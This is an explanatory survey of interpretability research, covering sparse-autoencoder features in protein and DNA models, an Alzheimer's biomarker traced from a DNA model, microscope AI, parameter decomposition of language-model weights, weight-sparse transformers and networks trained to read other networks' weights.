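In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied a small version of ESM-2, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden amino acids from the rest of a protein. Each of its six layers has 320 activations per amino acid. For each layer, they trained sparse autoencoders with 10,240 features on activations from five million proteins.

They then compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators label the parts of proteins. The comparison covered 433 concepts, such as binding sites and structural patterns. It used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a feature's activations that fall where the label applies) with recall (the share of labelled cases that the feature finds):

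*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

One feature activates on only two positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Its precision was perfect, but because the labelled regions are hundreds of amino acids long, its recall by amino acid was 0.011 and its F1 score would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted recall by region. The feature activated in all 45 regions in the test set, which raises its F1 score to 1. Counting by region avoids penalizing narrow features, but it also makes matches easier, because a single activation in a region counts as finding it.

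In the best layer, 2,548 features scored above 0.5 for some concept, both on the proteins used to find the match and on 25,000 others. No layer had more than 46 neurons that did so. The features covered up to 143 concepts, and the neurons up to 15. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds still responded to one kind of amino acid. The amino acid features can therefore come from the data alone, while those that match Swiss-Prot concepts depend on what the model learned.

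A lower score doesn't always mean a worse feature. Three similar features matched a family of barrel-shaped bacterial transport proteins, with scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first responds to that family, and the other two to barrel-shaped proteins more generally.

### Naming and checking a feature

Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features. To describe others, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of proteins for each of 1,200 features, with database information and the feature's strongest activation in each protein. Claude wrote a description of each feature, then used it to predict the feature's strongest activation in proteins it had not seen. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. This tests how well a description predicts which proteins activate a feature, but not which amino acids within them do.

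Researchers can test whether the model uses a feature by changing it. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three of the features activate at these regular positions. Simon and Zou strengthened these features on one glycine in a short sequence, which raised the probability the model gave to glycine at a hidden position three places later. Changing features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where they made the change. The periodic features evidently help the model continue a repeating pattern. Simon and Zou chose this example because the effect is easy to measure, and they expect more complex concepts to be harder to test.

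*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* checked the model's features against laboratory experiments on mutated proteins. The more positions at which a mutation weakened a feature matched to a known function, the more function the protein lost in the experiments.

Some features revealed gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One activates on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif found in a large family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and another database, InterPro, records the motif in the remaining protein. A second feature revealed missing labels for part of a group of protein-cutting enzymes, which other databases confirmed. Both cases were omissions from Swiss-Prot rather than discoveries. A third feature suggested where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar-carrying molecule and magnesium,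 but Simon and Zou say that these sites still need validation.

Features can also suggest new factors that may give a protein a useful property. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) studied a model trained to predict how well small antibodies withstand heat. Some features matched amino acids known to be stabilising, and others pointed to candidates that nobody had characterised. Experts still had to interpret the features by hand.

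A motif feature lies between a stored fact and a general rule. It applies to many proteins, including new ones, but does not capture why the motif works. Earlier research suggests that protein models mostly store patterns of amino acids that evolved together, rather than learning the physics of folding. Simon and Zou could not determine how many of ESM-2's features do more than recognise memorised motifs.

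### A feature for viral DNA

Evo 2 is a model trained on genomes from all domains of life to predict the next letter of DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025), Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on one layer of the model's 7-billion-parameter version. To name features, they compared stretches of DNA that contain a known element with stretches that don't, and looked for the features whose activations differed most.

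In one search, the researchers looked for a feature that activates on prophages, viral genomes that have become part of a bacterium's DNA. Using 100 bacterial genomes where the program geNomad had marked prophages, they selected the feature that was most active in the prophages compared with the surrounding DNA. This feature also activated on known prophages in *E. coli*, including a degraded one.

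The same feature activated on CRISPR spacers. Bacteria store these pieces of foreign DNA, often from viruses, between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. To test whether Evo 2 had memorised viral sequences, Brixi and colleagues scrambled the spacers, and the feature still activated. The feature must therefore use the surrounding repeats, following a rule about where viral DNA tends to appear. But the scrambled spacers were no longer viral DNA, so "viral DNA" does not exactly describe what the feature detects.

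Other features marked where protein-coding stretches of human genes begin and end. They also marked the same boundaries in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. This is a fairly easy test of generalisation because mammoth genes closely resemble those of other mammals.

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for DNA models, tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature activated cleanly on prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or activated elsewhere. After smoothing and filtering, the signal scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, the program that supplied the original labels, scored about 0.79.

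Unexpected detections in the benchmark also rarely turned out to be new prophages. Scans with several DNA models produced 305 candidate regions missing from the reference annotations. The researchers reviewed each one by hand and judged 22 likely and 92 possible viruses. Many of the rest seemed to be other kinds of mobile DNA, which resemble prophages.

### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

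In January 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, proposed a marker of Alzheimer's disease that was not on any list of known concepts for the disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how they found it in Pleiades, Prima Mente's model of human DNA.

Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for a DNA letter or a methyl group. Methyl groups are chemical tags that help control which genes are active, and their pattern differs between cell types. Some of the training data came from cell-free DNA, the fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein clusters called nucleosomes, which partly protect it from being cut. About 147 pairs of letters wrap around each cluster, and a common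 fragment length is 167 pairs, including a short connecting piece. The length of a fragment therefore contains information about how its DNA was packed and how the cell died.

To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente trained a second network to combine Pleiades' activations, first across the fragments from each region of the genome and then across regions. The training group was 81 people from an Oxford University study. About half had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's, and the two groups were similar in age and sex.

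Goodfire used probes to test what the activations encode. The probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation easily, but its place in the genome was harder to recover. To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and calculated how strongly each feature affected the prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

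Pleiades represents length along a U-shaped curve, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts. Goodfire looked for lengths where the shape of the curve suggested that the model treats them differently, and 167 stood out. But its report describes 167 as a point of minimum curvature in one passage and as a peak in another, so this part of the evidence is hard to interpret.

### A simpler classifier

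The researchers next built a classifier that doesn't need Pleiades:

1. For each of 354 genome regions, they calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core. This gave 2,478 candidate inputs.
2. They replaced each value with its rank among the same person's regions. If poor handling shortened all of a person's fragments equally, the ranks for median length would stay the same.
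3. They drew 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the 11 inputs that proved useful in at least 90 of them.
4. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, like a single unit in Hinton's network.

The researchers tested the classifier on 25 people from OPTIMA, a separate Oxford study of memory and ageing. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen person without the disease. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, they built other classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

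| Inputs | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three on its own, but its interval overlaps widely with the other two intervals. With only 25 people, one person can change the result noticeably. If 12 were patients, ranking one of them last instead of first would lower the score by 0.08. The best scores may also be somewhat too high, since all six classifiers used the same test group.

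These scores measure the simple classifier's accuracy, not its fidelity to Pleiades.

### Is it a discovery?

Fragment length might reflect how laboratories handled the blood. Blood cells that burst while a sample is waiting, for example, release their own DNA and change the mix of lengths. Ranking the regions removes only effects that leave their order unchanged. The OPTIMA result is more reassuring, because an accident of collection or sequencing in the first study would be unlikely to help in the second. It could still help if both studies handled patients' samples differently from those of healthy volunteers. Goodfire acknowledges that the signal may come from such a confounder rather than the disease.

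Age is a less likely explanation because patients and controls in the training group had similar ages, which gave the classifier little opportunity to rely on age. Participants' ages did differ between the two studies, however, so a larger trial should check whether the score still separates patients from controls of the same age.

The researchers also tested their final classifier on people with and without Parkinson's disease, and it scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. This suggests that it doesn't simply detect damage to the nervous system, although a classifier can also fail on a new dataset for technical reasons. The test did not examine whether the classifier can distinguish Alzheimer's from other causes of dementia, which is what doctors would most need.

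Specialists already knew from years of cancer research that fragment lengths can reveal disease, and Goodfire drew on that research when it chose its seven measures. The systematic use of fragment lengths for Alzheimer's seems to be new. A researcher familiar with the cancer studies could have tried this without a neural network, much as Davis argued that ordinary statistics might have found the pattern in the knots. Pleiades gave the team a reason to try length first, and Goodfire describes this kind of prioritising as the main contribution.

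On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result the "first major finding" in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained for general use). That seems premature, since the result comes from 25 test subjects and has no established biological mechanism. Goodfire said in January that validation in larger groups was under way. No independent team appears to have published a replication or a detailed criticism since.

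### Microscope AI

The Alzheimer's project resembles an older proposal called microscope AI, which Evan Hubinger described in the 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, credits a colleague, Nick Cammarata, with the name, and Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen with much of the thinking behind the idea.

The proposal is to train a model to predict data, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and have people, rather than the model, act on that knowledge. In Olah's example, people normally use Google Translate for its translations, but using it as a microscope would give them access to the knowledge of languages inside it. Similarly, a clinic could calculate the 11 measures of fragment length without running Pleiades.

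The argument for safety is that an agent pursuing goals in the world can go wrong in many more ways than a model that people only inspect. Still, Olah agreed that microscopes would probably be less competitive than agents, since people would have to extract and apply the knowledge themselves. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to check models for problems before release.

Another objection is that the most useful knowledge may be lost when it is translated into human terms. Olah expected models to develop clearer and more recognisable concepts as they approached human ability, then increasingly alien ones as they surpassed it. People might still learn some of these alien concepts with enough effort, as the grandmasters apparently did from AlphaZero's examples. Hubinger thought that people assisted by AI might continue to understand models that had surpassed human ability.

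Fragment length was easy to translate because biologists already had a name for it and ways to measure it. But the nine features respond to length in different ways, so they may encode something more complicated, and the seven measures might capture only part of it. Running Pleiades' full classifier and the simple one on the same new patients would help estimate what the translation lost. If the full classifier did clearly better, it would be using something that the 11 measures leave out. Detecting a modest difference would take far more than 25 people.

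## Splitting a language model's weights into simple parts

Goodfire traced the Alzheimer's classifier's decisions to nine features, but a list of features does not show how a network's weights compute them. Goodfire explains in its *Paper Summary* of later work on language models that activations are only the inputs and outputs of each computation.

The list also depends partly on the tool. A sparse autoencoder or transcoder with more features can replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. In the extreme case, it could use a separate feature for every training example. A narrow feature can also absorb some of a broad feature's cases. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might fail to activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. Narrow features are therefore weak evidence that a network stores separate facts,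 since the tool may have caused the splitting.

In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, began to split up a network's weights using a method called parameter decomposition. The method is designed to find components that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are needed on as few inputs as possible. In *All Science Papers*, Apollo Research gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights used to look up this fact could form one component, which the network could do without on inputs that don't involve the fact.

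### A weight matrix as a sum of components

The simplest components of a weight matrix have rank one. Such a component measures how far the input points in one direction, v, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, u, to the output. Its entry in row i and column j is uᵢ·vⱼ, and the whole matrix is a sum:

*W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …*

Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit also divided matrices in this way, but the size of each matrix limited the number of components. Parameter decomposition allows more components than a matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate computations that are in superposition.

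The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of component A, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and component B, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

| Input | Output of A | Output of B | Output of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| (2, 0) | (4, 4) | (2, −2) | (6, 2) |

The first input needs only A and the second needs only B. None of the four original weights belongs to just one component, so nobody could find A and B by examining the weights one at a time.

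We could also split the same matrix into its two rows. These components are just as simple, but the network would need both of them on all three inputs. If most inputs resemble the first two in the table, the search should return A and B instead. The right decomposition therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

### Which components does an input need?

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output, kept a fixed number of the highest-ranked components, and trained them to reproduce the output on their own. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method required a great deal of computation. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many components an input would need, and gradients often give a poor estimate of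 what happens when a component is removed.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems in June 2025. They used rank-one components, which take up far less memory. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072, a component needs 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. They also trained small helper networks to predict each component's importance on each input, a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the program multiplies each component by a strength:

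*strength = g + (1 − g)·r, where r is a random number from 0 to 1*

A component with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be set to any strength and the output should stay the same. In the example above, B can have an importance of 0 on the input (1, 1), because the output is (4, 4) with B on, off or halfway. The training penalises high importance, so the helper networks learn to give as many components as possible a low importance.

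Partial removal matters because components can cancel each other out. Suppose that on some input, component C adds 5 to an output and component D subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both would pass as unnecessary in a test that removed all the supposedly unnecessary components together. Removing only D would shift the output by 5. Both should count as important because the network's answer depends on the balance between them.

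The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two that had been very difficult for the first version. But random strengths test a decomposition only in typical cases. With C and D at random strengths, the average error is about 1.7, a third of the worst possible error. The gap between the average and worst errors grows with the number of components, because random errors partly cancel.

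Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary to the training. The adversary is an optimisation procedure that adjusts the strengths of the supposedly unnecessary components to change the output as much as possible, while the main training minimises that change. Without the adversary, they got decompositions whose outputs could be made worse than random guesses. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

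The adversary should also prevent feature splitting. Suppose the program made two copies of component A and marked each as important on different inputs. The extra copy would make the components add up to too much, but a leftover component could cancel it. VPD has a leftover matrix, which makes up any difference between the components and the original weights, but its importance is always 0. The adversary can therefore switch it off and both copies on, which would change the output for (1, 1) from (4, 4) to (8, 8).

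An unlimited adversary would be too strict a test. Suppose 100 unneeded components each slightly affect an output, 50 by 0.1 and 50 by −0.1. At random strengths, they typically shift it by about 0.3 in total, but an adversary that keeps only the positive ones can shift it by 5. This noise is a normal result of superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition, so it must find systematic faults rather than exploit the noise on one text. They have no firm answer on how much resistance to the adversary a decomposition needs.

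VPD also has a new penalty to separate unrelated computations that happen to fit into one rank-one component. The penalty grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a component is needed. A component needed on 500 tokens has a penalty of about 4,480, while two components needed on 250 tokens each have a combined penalty of about 3,990.

### Ten thousand components

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on varied text. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices. The program allowed up to 38,912 components but used only 9,972. Each token needed an average of 205 components, about 2% of those used.

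They measured how well the components predict new text, and compared the result with the original model at earlier points in its training.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of the original training needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components on, leftover matrix removed | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded components at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unneeded components off | 2.94 | 12% |

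All the components together almost match the original model, but those marked as important on each token predict text only about as well as the model did an eighth of the way through training. Models improve quickly early in training and slowly later, so this loss is less drastic than it sounds, but a description that uses only the important components still leaves out much of what the model learned late in training.

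The adversary can also still break the decomposition. After 20 steps of searching, it changed the output probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means two sets of probabilities are identical. After 160 steps the divergence was 25, which means the outputs had almost nothing in common.

To test for feature splitting, the researchers ran VPD with half, twice and four times as much room for components. The number in regular use, counted slightly more strictly, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the room available. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't produce narrower components just because it has room for them.

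In a second comparison, 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with only 2.7% of components in two VPD runs of different sizes. This is less convincing than the first comparison because VPD components often have no close match in another run. Across runs that differed only in their random starting values, the average similarity between a component's direction and its best match was about 0.5, where 1 is identical, while transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a list of 10,000 components is one of many possible descriptions of the model rather than an inventory of its rules.

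The components tended to respond to coherent kinds of text. In one test, researchers gave a language model a set of examples and asked it to pick out the only one that did not activate a component. When they ignored very low importance values, the model did about as well as it did with transcoder features.

### Attention spread across heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, and attribution graphs over features don't explain attention patterns. VPD splits attention matrices into components, as it does any other weight matrix. A head's score for two tokens comes from a query matrix, applied to the current token, and a key matrix, applied to the earlier one. If each matrix is a sum of components, the score is a sum of contributions from pairs of components. The second layer of the model has 15 query components and 48 key components in use, giving 720 pairs.

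One head in this layer gives most of its attention to the previous token, but the weights responsible span several heads. In these heads, one query component and one key component, both needed on more than 96% of tokens, interact most strongly when two tokens are close together. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query component from the model, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, and no other query component had a comparable effect.

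Other pairs are more specialised. In one, the query component responds to verbs such as "is" and the key component responds to "it", so together they detect phrases like "it is". These computations are rules in the sense that they apply to any text with the right form.

### Her crown

The model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with probability 0.586. To find out how, the researchers looked for the smallest set of components that kept this prediction while an adversary varied all the others. The set had 150 components, which they drew as an attribution graph.

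Two paths contribute most. One starts at "princess", where components in the first layer detect that the word refers to a female, and the last attention layer carries this information to "lost". Removing the last component on this path changed the model's top prediction to "his". The other path starts at "lost" and makes pronouns such as "her" more likely after a verb of this kind.

Without the adversary, the same search produced a graph of six components, almost exactly the main parts of the two paths. These six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did, and they also worked for "The lady lost". But when an adversary varied the other components, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six are enough to produce the answer only if everything else is switched off. In the full model, everything else is on, and other components must suppress competing predictions.

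A second example supports this criticism more directly. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention output components at "v" from the original model lowers this to 0.015. Removing them from the graph lowers it to 0.021 if an adversary varies the components outside the graph, but leaves it near 1 if those outside components are turned off. Only the adversarial test therefore shows that the removed components matter.

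Many earlier studies found circuits by switching off the rest of a network in one fixed way, and Bushnaq and colleagues think many of these circuits are probably incomplete for the same reason. The argument seems strong, though their own large graph isn't complete either. With the adversary active, it gives "her" a probability of 0.443, somewhat lower than the model does.

For "The prince lost", the adversarial search found 160 components, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess graph. A six-component graph for the prince sentence contains no specifically male signal. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only those six components, the model predicted "his". It may have learned to default to "his" unless a female word overrides it, which would be simpler than learning a separate rule for each sex.

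However, an attribution graph reduces each influence to a single number, and nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues think a full explanation must describe how components combine inside the nonlinear units, which they have not yet done.

### Changing one component

If a component has a specific role, changing it should have a specific effect. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a component that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons in ordinary text. They kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with the one that makes the token "o" more likely. The edited model completes emoticons as surprised faces, ":o", and the edit required no training.

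For comparison, they fine-tuned the same weight matrix with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of extra weights. They measured side effects in the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and in the rest of the data.

| Fine-tuning examples | Side effects near emoticons, compared with the manual edit | Side effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | smaller | larger |
| 947 | smaller | smaller |

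Fine-tuning with enough examples is therefore more precise. The manual edit is easier to understand and might be useful where labelled examples are scarce. In this experiment, though, the decomposition also supplied the labels, because the fine-tuning examples came from text on which the chosen component was important. The researchers say they picked a favourable case, since the model has a few components that deal almost exclusively with emoticons.

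### The cost, and a way to reduce it

VPD uses a single helper network to predict the importance of all 38,912 components at every token. The helper is a transformer whose published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The decomposition ran for 400,000 steps and processed about 13 billion tokens, compared with about 52 billion in the model's original training. If computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, the helper alone used about twice as much computation as training the model did. The adversary adds more passes through the model at every step.

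The results also depend on the settings. If the penalty on importance is too high, the decomposition collapses, and if it is too low, too many components are active at once. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model. The learning rates of the main training and the adversary need some of the most careful tuning. Researchers can tell when the settings are right for a toy network because they already know its mechanisms, but they can't check the settings for a language model this way.

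*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, ICML workshop, 2026) reduces the computation required by decomposing only the parts of the weights that the model uses on a chosen set of inputs. The rest of each weight matrix goes into a catch-all matrix. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can switch off the catch-all matrix, so the components must reproduce the model's behavior without it. On ordinary text the catch-all matrix stays on, and training discourages the components from being active unless they are needed.

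In one experiment, they applied this method to the four-layer model's processing of CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. It took about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition and found 1,638 components. A model made only of these components behaved much like the original on CSS but failed on English and on other programming languages. The model also uses many of these components for other kinds of text, so removing them all would harm its performance on more than CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey could instead remove individual components that specialise in CSS, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

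In a smaller experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model on just two conventional lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", whose endings it has memorised. This gave 77 components. They also decomposed the model on each line separately. Of the 77 components, 18 matched components found only for numpy, 19 matched ones found only for pandas, 32 matched ones found for both, and eight had no strong match. So even a memorised ending seems to depend on both specific associations and weights that the two lines share.

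They repeated the experiment in a model with 12 layers and found 248 components. When they removed those specific to the two lines, the model no longer produced either ending, with almost no effect on other text. They then took one pair of components in an attention matrix and another in an MLP matrix. Within each pair, they swapped the directions in which the components write and adjusted their sizes. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np".

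The exchange is better evidence than the erasure because nothing in the decomposition's training rewarded it. Earlier methods of editing facts calculate a change to the weights that produces a new answer, whereas the exchange used connections already in the model. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried the exchange only on these two pairs, and they expect facts about the world to be harder to edit than short memorised phrases. If a model has several mechanisms for one task, the method may find only one and leave the others in the catch-all matrix. The 12-layer model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, so this test of the method was far below the scale of the largest language models.

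### Training a network with few weights

Another way to get readable weights is to train a new network in which most weights are zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers that predict Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the share they kept during training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

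The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the error low, replacing each removed part with its average activation.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The complete circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other places where the network reads or writes a value) joined by nine weights:

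1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron turns on for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position.
3. The copied signal makes the matching closing mark more likely.

The circuit works with any text between the marks, so it is a rule in much the same sense as the hand-built network that counts its inputs. It uses nine of the 41 connections between its main parts and the rest of the network, so those parts may have other functions in other contexts. Some of its nodes respond to more than one thing across the full training data.

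A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding tokens, and checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from the weights that this method would fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. The full network made this mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure before testing for it is strong evidence for the circuit.

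On average over the tasks, the sparse network's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. But in a network of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the predictions worse as well as the circuits smaller. A larger network can recover the lost accuracy, but computers handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The team had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses a larger model, with about 416 million parameters, but sets at most 90% of the weights to zero.

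The circuits could also be incomplete for the reason Bushnaq and colleagues give, since holding every removed part at its average is a single fixed test. J. Drori made a related criticism in a 2026 post, that weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful to the network. Gao and colleagues did show that their circuits are necessary as well as sufficient, because performance on the task collapsed when they removed only the circuit. This shows that the network uses the circuit, but the circuit could still be missing parts.

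A weight-sparse network doesn't directly explain the models people already use. Gao and colleagues report early results from connecting the two by training a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with small translators between their activations at each layer. In August 2026, other researchers proposed rewriting each of the ordinary network's weight matrices as the product of two sparse matrices and treating the intermediate values as the units of a circuit. This method needs less than 1% of the data that transcoders need, and they tried it on models with up to 27 billion parameters. They still had to fine-tune the sparse matrices' nonzero entries to replace every attention and MLP matrix in a model at once.

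### Describing single weights in words

If a network has few enough weights, it might be possible to describe what each one does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this automatically in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026). For each sampled weight, their program sets the weight to zero and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then reads the passages around those tokens and writes up to 100 short descriptions of when the weight matters, each as code that returns yes or no for any token.

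To score a description, the program removes the weight everywhere and then restores it only where the description applies. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004 and restoring it in those places leaves the loss 0.0001 above its original value, the description accounts for 75% of the effect. Restoring the weight only where the description doesn't apply should recover no more than 25%. The description must also apply to at most half of all tokens, because one that applied to every token would account for the whole effect.

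One weight in Gao and colleagues' sparse model matters on the words "import" and "from". This description accounted for all of the weight's effect, and restoring the weight only on other words recovered none of it.

The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero weights passed. The strictest test requires a description to hold up reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
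|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (ordinary) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

As the two-component example suggests, single weights in the ordinary models almost never have a simple description that holds up. Sparse training makes such descriptions much more common, though most nonzero weights still fail the strictest test. About a quarter of the weights that most affect the sparse models' predictions pass it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim see an advantage in studying weights as training left them, because components from a decomposition might partly reflect the decomposition method.

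A description that passes the test tells us when a weight matters but not what it does. Descriptions of weights can be more specific than descriptions of whole neurons. One neuron in the sparse model responds to numbers, and each of its nine input weights has its own description, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Nearly all the descriptions concern a single token or its immediate neighbours. None describes a condition that holds across a passage, such as being inside an open quotation, even though the quotation circuit in the same family of models tracks that condition. The circuit's rule depends on how the weights are connected, so even a complete set of descriptions of single weights could leave it out.

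## Language models that read another network's weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a language model to describe single weights, but gave it only passages of text, not the weights. Parameter decomposition also requires someone to interpret each component. Other researchers have tried to automate the whole process, from reading a network's weights to stating what the network has learned.

### Turning a network into a program

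In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues published MIPS, a program that rewrites small recurrent networks as Python code. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS does not use a language model. It has four steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes on a task and keep the simplest one that solves it.
2. Transform the weights into a simpler form that computes the same function.
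3. Work out which bits or whole numbers the hidden states stand for.
4. Search for short formulas that give the next hidden state and the output, and print them as a Python program.

One network had learned to add two binary numbers, starting from the last digit. In the program that MIPS produced, one bit holds the carry. The output digit is 1 if an odd number of the three bits (the two digits and the carry) are 1, and the next carry is 1 if at least two of them are. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program twice outputs 0 and carries 1, then outputs 1. Written from right to left, the outputs give 100, which is 4.

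MIPS solved 32 of 62 test tasks, and the language model GPT-4 solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. The third step works only if the hidden states fall on separate points that can represent bits or whole numbers. A language model's features overlap and vary continuously, so the method would find few such points there.

### A model trained to read weights

A network's weights determine what it does on any input. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) therefore asks why researchers don't simply train a second network to turn those weights into an interpretation. Much of the earlier work of this kind predicted only summary facts, such as a network's test accuracy or its training settings.

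Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) set a harder task in *Weight Oracles*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, to read a small transformer's weights and predict its output for a given input. The small transformers have one block and about 2,000 parameters, and they sort sequences of four tokens into ten classes. Qwen receives each row of a weight matrix as one vector, tagged with the matrix it came from. It gets a different transformer at every training step, so it can't succeed by memorising one set of weights.

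Most of a transformer's arithmetic consists of weighted sums. The reader's accuracy on weighted sums stayed at chance, 10%, for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to around 92%, another case of grokking. Without the tags, the reader never learned them.

Kabra and colleagues next asked the reader to compute a whole MLP layer at once. The result is h + W₂·f(W₁·h), where h is the vector that enters the layer, W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, and f is the nonlinear function. Accuracy rose to 45% and then plateaued.

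The cause was the first term, h. The layer adds to h rather than replacing it, so h alone is already a rough guess at the result. Suppose the task is to identify the largest entry of the result, and h is (3, 1, 0). If the layer adds (0.2, −0.5, 0.4), the first entry is largest with or without the layer. A classifier that received h and none of the MLP weights scored 45.1%. The reader was apparently using the same shortcut and ignoring the matrices it was meant to read. Without that comparison, 45% on a ten-way choice would have looked like partial success at reading weights.

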